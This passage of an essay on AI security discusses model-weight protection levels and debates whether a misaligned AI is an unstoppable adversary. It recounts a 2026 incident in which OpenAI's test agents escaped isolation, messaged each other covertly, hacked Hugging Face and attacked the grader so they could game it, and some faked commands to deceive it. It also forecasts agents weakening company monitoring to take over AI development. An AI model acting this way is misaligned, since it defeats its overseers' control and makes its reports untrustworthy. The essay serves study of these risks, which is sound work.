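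The answer still works for smaller AI companies. If a company reaches SL4, a state has to use one of its few OC5 operations to steal from it, and may decide that another target matters more. Delay helps even the leading company. If open-weight models still trail the best closed ones by roughly the three months that Epoch AI estimated, a theft that takes two years yields a model no better than those anyone can already download for free. Stolen techniques may keep their value for longer, and so would a model that gave its owner a decisive advantage within weeks.

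The second objection is that SL5 would make a company too slow to compete. Suppose a company is nine months ahead of its nearest rival, and SL5 would shorten that lead by three months every year. If the rival steals the weights, the company loses its whole lead. Considering only its lead, the company should adopt SL5 if doing so lowers the yearly chance of theft by more than 33 percentage points, for example from 50 percent to 15. If the chance is already only 20 percent, SL5 isn't worth it to the company even if it prevents every theft.

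This calculation leaves out everyone else, as Change Healthcare's did. If criminals get a model that can write exploits, and they remove its safeguards, most of the victims will be people who had no say in how well the company protected it. That is a good argument for governments to pay for some of the security or require it of every competitor, so that no company falls behind by being careful. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach that level. But SL5 isn't necessary for every model. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* reports Nevo's view that even a government-scale AI project would need it only against a highly capable adversary with its own AI project, such as China.

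The task force's plan to prepare early and decide later is a sensible response to both objections. A company can construct a shielded building now without making anyone use it. But the company may wait too long to turn on the remaining protections, because doing so will always slow it down and a theft in progress may not be visible.

### What a single scale leaves out

RAND acknowledges that its scale combines funding, expertise, staff, access and infrastructure into one number. Each category also includes all the abilities of the ones below it, so an OC4 operation is assumed to have everything an OC3 insider has. In practice, though, a foreign agency with 100 people may spend a year trying to get the access that one resentful engineer already has. The same problem arose with the five ways in which attackers differ.

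The scale leaves out motive, but motive affects what a company should prepare for. An extortionist who steals the weights will tell the company in order to demand money. A spy will try to keep the theft secret for years. An employee who believes that AI should be free may publish the weights, and guarding the company's own copies then serves no purpose. Logs and alarms are vital against the spy, but they come too late against the employee unless they stop the copying.

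A company can avoid some of this by starting from the list of attack routes instead of the overall level. If it is worried about the engineer, it can limit who has access, require a second person's approval, and let staff use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult. It can leave the radio shielding for later. RAND recommends adapting the scale this way when a real attacker doesn't match a category. However, its categories all describe people trying to steal a model, and a model that acts on its own would need a different analysis.

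## Whether a misaligned AI is an attacker nothing stops

A misaligned AI, one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, could attack people without any thief or spy directing it. If it were far more capable than people, it would seem to belong in the Mossad's group, or above it. No prominent writer seems to have applied Mickens's joke to AI in so many words, but an argument modeled on the two-tier split would go like this:

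1. A misaligned AI far more capable than people belongs to the upper group of attackers.
2. Nothing stops an attacker in the upper group.
3. Therefore the only defense is not to build such an AI.

Mickens's readers can relax about the Mossad because they can't do anything about it. For AI, the same premise leads to the opposite advice. The Mossad already exists, but nobody has to build a dangerous AI, so people who think nothing could stop one have a strong reason to prevent anyone from building it.

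The conclusion "Don't build it" also assumes that developers can't reliably build an equally capable AI that is aligned, or can't tell which kind they have built. That assumption isn't on the list, because the premises are only about an AI that is already misaligned.

### The case for not building it

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns about the dangers of advanced AI. In *AI safety mindset*, an Arbital page that he and others last updated in 2017, he compares designing a safe AI to designing a cipher. A bridge designer needs one design that stays up, while a cryptographer needs one that defeats every attack opponents can think of. Even if every attack so far has failed, the next one may succeed. Yudkowsky thinks an AI smarter than people would pose a similar problem for its designers, because it might achieve its aims in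 ways they never considered.

His main example is AIXI, a theoretical AI that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined mathematically. AIXI does whatever will maximize a number, its reward. Hutter imagined that its creators would control this number and raise it when AIXI did what they wanted. Nick Hay, one of his students, pointed out that AIXI could get a higher reward by taking control of the number from its creators. AIXI would then be doing what its definition requires, not malfunctioning.

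Yudkowsky also criticizes designers who assume their adversary will give up, such as an amateur who invents a cipher, sees that the output looks random, and expects an attacker to look at it and go away. He thinks people make the same mistake when they suppose that an AI on an isolated server is harmless, and that they should ask what they would try if they were locked in there themselves and refused to give up.

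This is a good reason to distrust a defense that only its inventor has tested, but it doesn't show that nothing stops the upper group. Good ciphers resist major governments, as Schneier wrote in 1996. Experts trust them because other experts have spent years failing to break them, and because there are mathematical reasons to expect them to hold. Arbital's article recommends the same outside scrutiny for AI and, where possible, the same kind of mathematical support, but nobody has yet worked out how to make a whole AI system safe.

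Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, go further in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers grow an AI by training it rather than designing it part by part, so they can't choose its aims precisely. In their view, an AI with the wrong aims and far greater abilities than people would win a conflict with humanity, and nobody would be left to correct the mistake. *The Problem*, an online statement of a similar case, argues that AI progress won't stop at the human level and that human-level systems would probably lead quickly to AI that is much better than people at everything, including science and war.

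If that is right, putting such an AI in the Mossad's group understates the danger, because the Mossad's officers are people and can't do science that the rest of the world doesn't understand.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that the book offers vague theory, parables and analogies instead of evidence. All three work in AI and write that their critics accuse them of helping to destroy the world, so they have a stake in the dispute. But their charge of unfalsifiability is much the same as Herley's complaint about security advice. If "superintelligence" just means an AI that can defeat any defense, then no defense can stop it, by definition, and the question is whether anyone can build one. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, also treats important parts of the book's case as open.

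Still, the lack of direct evidence isn't very reassuring, because the most direct evidence that a superintelligence can defeat humanity would be a superintelligence that had already done it. People who want to know earlier have to rely on theory and on the behavior of weaker systems.

### Whether training creates an adversary

AI researcher Quintin Pope, who wrote *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023) in reply to a podcast interview with Yudkowsky, thinks the comparison with security is fundamentally mistaken. Attackers study a cipher for weaknesses, whereas training an AI means repeatedly adjusting its numbers so that its output scores better, and that process is not an adversary. According to a summary of the post, Pope points out that people manage most activities without a security mindset, including raising children, which he considers an important parallel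 to training an AI.

Pope also rejects Yudkowsky's frequent comparison of AI training to evolution. Evolution "trained" humans to pass on their genes, yet people use contraception and eat too much ice cream. Pope replies that evolution could shape human values only indirectly, through the brain's learning process and built-in rewards, whereas training acts directly on an AI's values and thinking. People came to like ice cream because eating it activated those rewards. He thinks developers should therefore avoid rewarding an AI for bad actions, though he admits that this isn't easy.

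The answer to Pope is that a harmless training process may still produce a harmful AI. Training favors whatever scores well, which sometimes includes cheating. A developer who unknowingly rewards cheating may end up with an AI that looks for ways around the rules, including rules the developer adds later. Pope accepts that a misaligned AI would be an adversary, but he and Yudkowsky disagree about how likely training is to produce one.

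That disagreement has no counterpart in the original joke, because someone worried about the Mossad can't retrain its officers. AI developers can influence their possible adversary before it has done anything. Arbital's article acknowledges that an AI "should not be an adversary" if everything goes right, although it calls this a large "if".

### One superintelligence or many

The computer scientist Boaz Barak (2025), in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, argues that humanity could survive even a superintelligence with hostile aims. Barak teaches at Harvard and works at OpenAI, but he was giving his own opinions. He thinks the harm an attacker can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's. For example, North Korea has more than 50 nuclear bombs and might well rule the world if it were transported 200 years into the past. Today it is poor and isolated because other countries are much stronger.

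Barak simplifies the problem by measuring intelligence in computing power, which people can use for attack, defense or ordinary business. Suppose defenders have 20 times as much as attackers. If AI makes attack five times more effective relative to defense, the defenders still have an effective lead of four to one, but they lose their lead if it makes attack 50 times more effective. Barak accepts that the balance could shift but doubts it would shift without limit. He also expects the difficulty of an attack to grow faster than its size. Killing a thousand people in one attack is much harder than killing the same number in many small ones, and killing everyone would be harder still.

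He concedes that nothing could stop a superintelligence with no rivals from dooming humanity if it wanted to, but he does not concede this about a misaligned AI in a world where most of the powerful AIs are on humanity's side.

It is hard to know whether defending AIs could be relied on against a misaligned one. Arbital's article warns against plans that set AIs against each other, because very capable AIs might find a way to cooperate. Barak's defenders are supposed to be aligned, so they should have no reason to join the attacker. But if developers have trained them all in the same way, they may all have the same hidden flaw, and then twenty of them would protect people little better than one.

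Barak also ranks detection above prevention. He quotes a former colleague, Butler Lampson, who said that burglars stay away from a house because of its alarm, not its lock. An attacker who wants a dangerous answer from an AI needs to get past its refusals only once, but has to escape detection on every attempt. Barak was thinking mainly of people who misuse AI, but the same reasoning applies to an AI that needs many steps to do serious harm. If each step has a 0.5 percent chance of setting off an alarm, and the chances are independent, the AI has less than a 1 percent chance of completing 1,000 steps unnoticed.

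The chances won't be independent if the AI can switch off the alarm in an early step. An alarm also stops an attacker only if someone responds to it, as OpenAI found out in July 2026.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

That month, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by using software tools. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent has to exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. It had also tried to keep the agents off the internet and separate from one another, but they found flaws in a shared internal service and used it to get online and leave each other messages.

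METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files this way, and about 700 that joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Two of its staff and a researcher from another nonprofit, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI.

Many of the agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed. The agents rarely gave up, and many tried to cheat. They soon worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task, but they believed the automated scorer would also check how they had got it. METR found that they attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn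 how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how the agents got their answers, so the attack gained them nothing.

The agents turned from the task to the system that graded it, as Hay had said AIXI would. They didn't need to hate people to do this. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who helped investigate the attack, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026).

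According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one machine, and copied four private code repositories and some internal data. They used several previously unknown flaws and login details left exposed on the public internet. In a separate series of attacks, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

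### How the companies found and stopped the agents

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its own AI, which picks out suspicious patterns in the company's security records. It also used AI to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events, in hours instead of the usual days. The commercial models it tried first refused to help because the records looked like an attack, so it ran an open-weight model on its own computers. *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which Hugging Face published on July 16 before it knew whose agents had attacked it, describes how the company closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials.

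This is some evidence for Barak's view that defenders can use AI to keep up. But Hugging Face was also lucky. METR reports that the attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on July 12, and METR doesn't know why so many ended at once. It is unclear how long the attack would have continued otherwise.

OpenAI noticed unusual activity on its own systems on July 19 and connected it to Hugging Face's intrusion the next day. It began stopping the tests, and by July 23 it had reportedly shut down all work with the group of models mainly responsible. It then found another version still in use and shut it down on July 29. Because the agents ran on its own computers, OpenAI could turn them off once it understood what was happening, which a victim of the Mossad cannot do to its attackers.

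It could have done so much earlier. In late May, an internal team saw an agent use the improvised message board. On June 27, two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to the ExploitGym test but advised that there was no need to stop the run. On July 5, after the shared service had crashed, OpenAI found that agents had taken control of it. The company made repairs and resumed testing two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed or failed to act on several signs.

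The alarm went off, but nobody with the authority to stop the tests understood what it meant. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI also claims that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is easier to claim afterwards, since OpenAI used what it learned from the attack to improve its monitoring. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) notes that the outside investigators were not asked to assess the safeguards, so the claim comes only from OpenAI.

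The agents were intermediate adversaries who fit neither of Mickens's groups. A strong password and some care would not have kept them out, because they could find new flaws in a company's servers. In skill they were closer to an agency than to a spammer, and they kept going for days. But they posted their plans on a message board that OpenAI could read, whereas an agency would have kept its plans secret. Some refused to take part because they considered the attack unethical, and a few acted to stop others from copying private data. Others deliberately ended their own runs to gather information for the group, which very few human criminals would do. The defenses that worked against the agents were the kind the two-tier split overlooks.

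### An adversary that people can inspect

The Hugging Face agents were not far more capable than people, so the case can't show whether anything would stop an AI that is. It does show some things developers can do before they face such an AI.

The first advantage is that developers can change the model. OpenAI later measured how often a model attacked the surrounding systems while taking the ExploitGym test. The rate fell by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT's customers normally get. OpenAI also reviewed a training run that had contributed to the main model. It found that complex cheating had increased during the run and that training had then reinforced it. This fits Pope's account of where bad behavior comes from, but it also shows how hard his advice is to follow, because OpenAI had been rewarding the behavior without realizing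 it.

Developers can also read what the agents wrote while they worked, as METR did with about 1,300 transcripts. No counterintelligence service gets such a record of an enemy's private reasoning. But the record may be false. In roughly 7 percent of the transcripts, METR found that an agent had pretended to run one command while running another. These were small tests that were easy to spot, and the agents were trying to fool the scorer, not the people investigating them, but the same trick would work on both.

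Ajeya Cotra (2026), one of the METR investigators, gives her personal view in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. She doubts that people will get such a clear warning again, because she thinks the agents weren't trying very hard to hide and later ones could hide much better. She expects that by early 2027 leading AI agents will probably be able to set up a hidden operation inside an AI company, using the company's own computers. If they then brought newer models into it and weakened the company's monitoring, they might eventually control the company's AI development.

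This is a forecast, and each step could fail. For example, the isolated networks that SL5 requires would make it harder for agents to get out or to reach the monitoring system. But the forecast doesn't depend on an AI beyond human understanding, since a thousand AIs with the skills of a good hacker could do what no single hacker can. *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues more generally that AIs would be dangerous even with roughly human abilities.

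### How long the middle stage lasts

An intelligence agency is already strong when it picks a target, but an AI far more capable than people will probably come after many weaker ones, and developers can learn from the weaker ones' failures. Pope expects AI abilities to grow smoothly, though perhaps quickly, without a sudden jump from outperforming people at some tasks to outperforming them at all tasks. A commenter on *The Problem* argues that if AIs about as capable as people exist for several years first, much stronger ones will arrive in a very different world, where the earlier AIs can help with defense.

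The length of this stage matters more than whether it exists. OpenAI's agents began leaving each other messages in mid-May, and the company published its account and new safeguards in late August, about three and a half months later. If every serious failure takes that long to understand and fix, a middle stage of three years leaves time for about ten rounds of learning, while one of six months leaves time for only one. Barak's and Pope's optimism would be much better founded if the stage lasted three years. If it lasted six months, Yudkowsky and Soares would have a good argument for stopping before the strongest systems arrive.

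### A risk that nobody can accept alone

Most people can ignore the Mossad because it has to choose its targets and has no reason to choose them. A misaligned AI that took over an AI company, or the armed forces that depended on it, would affect everyone, including people who had never used a computer, without having to choose individual targets. Its resources would still be limited, so making an attack harder could slow it down, but being unimportant would not protect anyone.

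Someone who decides not to defend against the Mossad is mostly risking their own secrets, but a company that builds a dangerous AI also puts everyone else at risk. If a company with 5,000 employees builds a system with a 1 percent chance of killing everyone on Earth, the expected number of deaths is about 80 million, of whom 50 work for the company. The employees may accept that risk for themselves in return for the benefits they hope for, but they can't accept it on behalf of the other eight billion people.

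One company can't remove the danger by refusing to build the AI either, because everyone is still exposed if a competitor builds it. The company that stops may also be the more careful of the two. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore call for an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence, which would have to bind every country able to build it.
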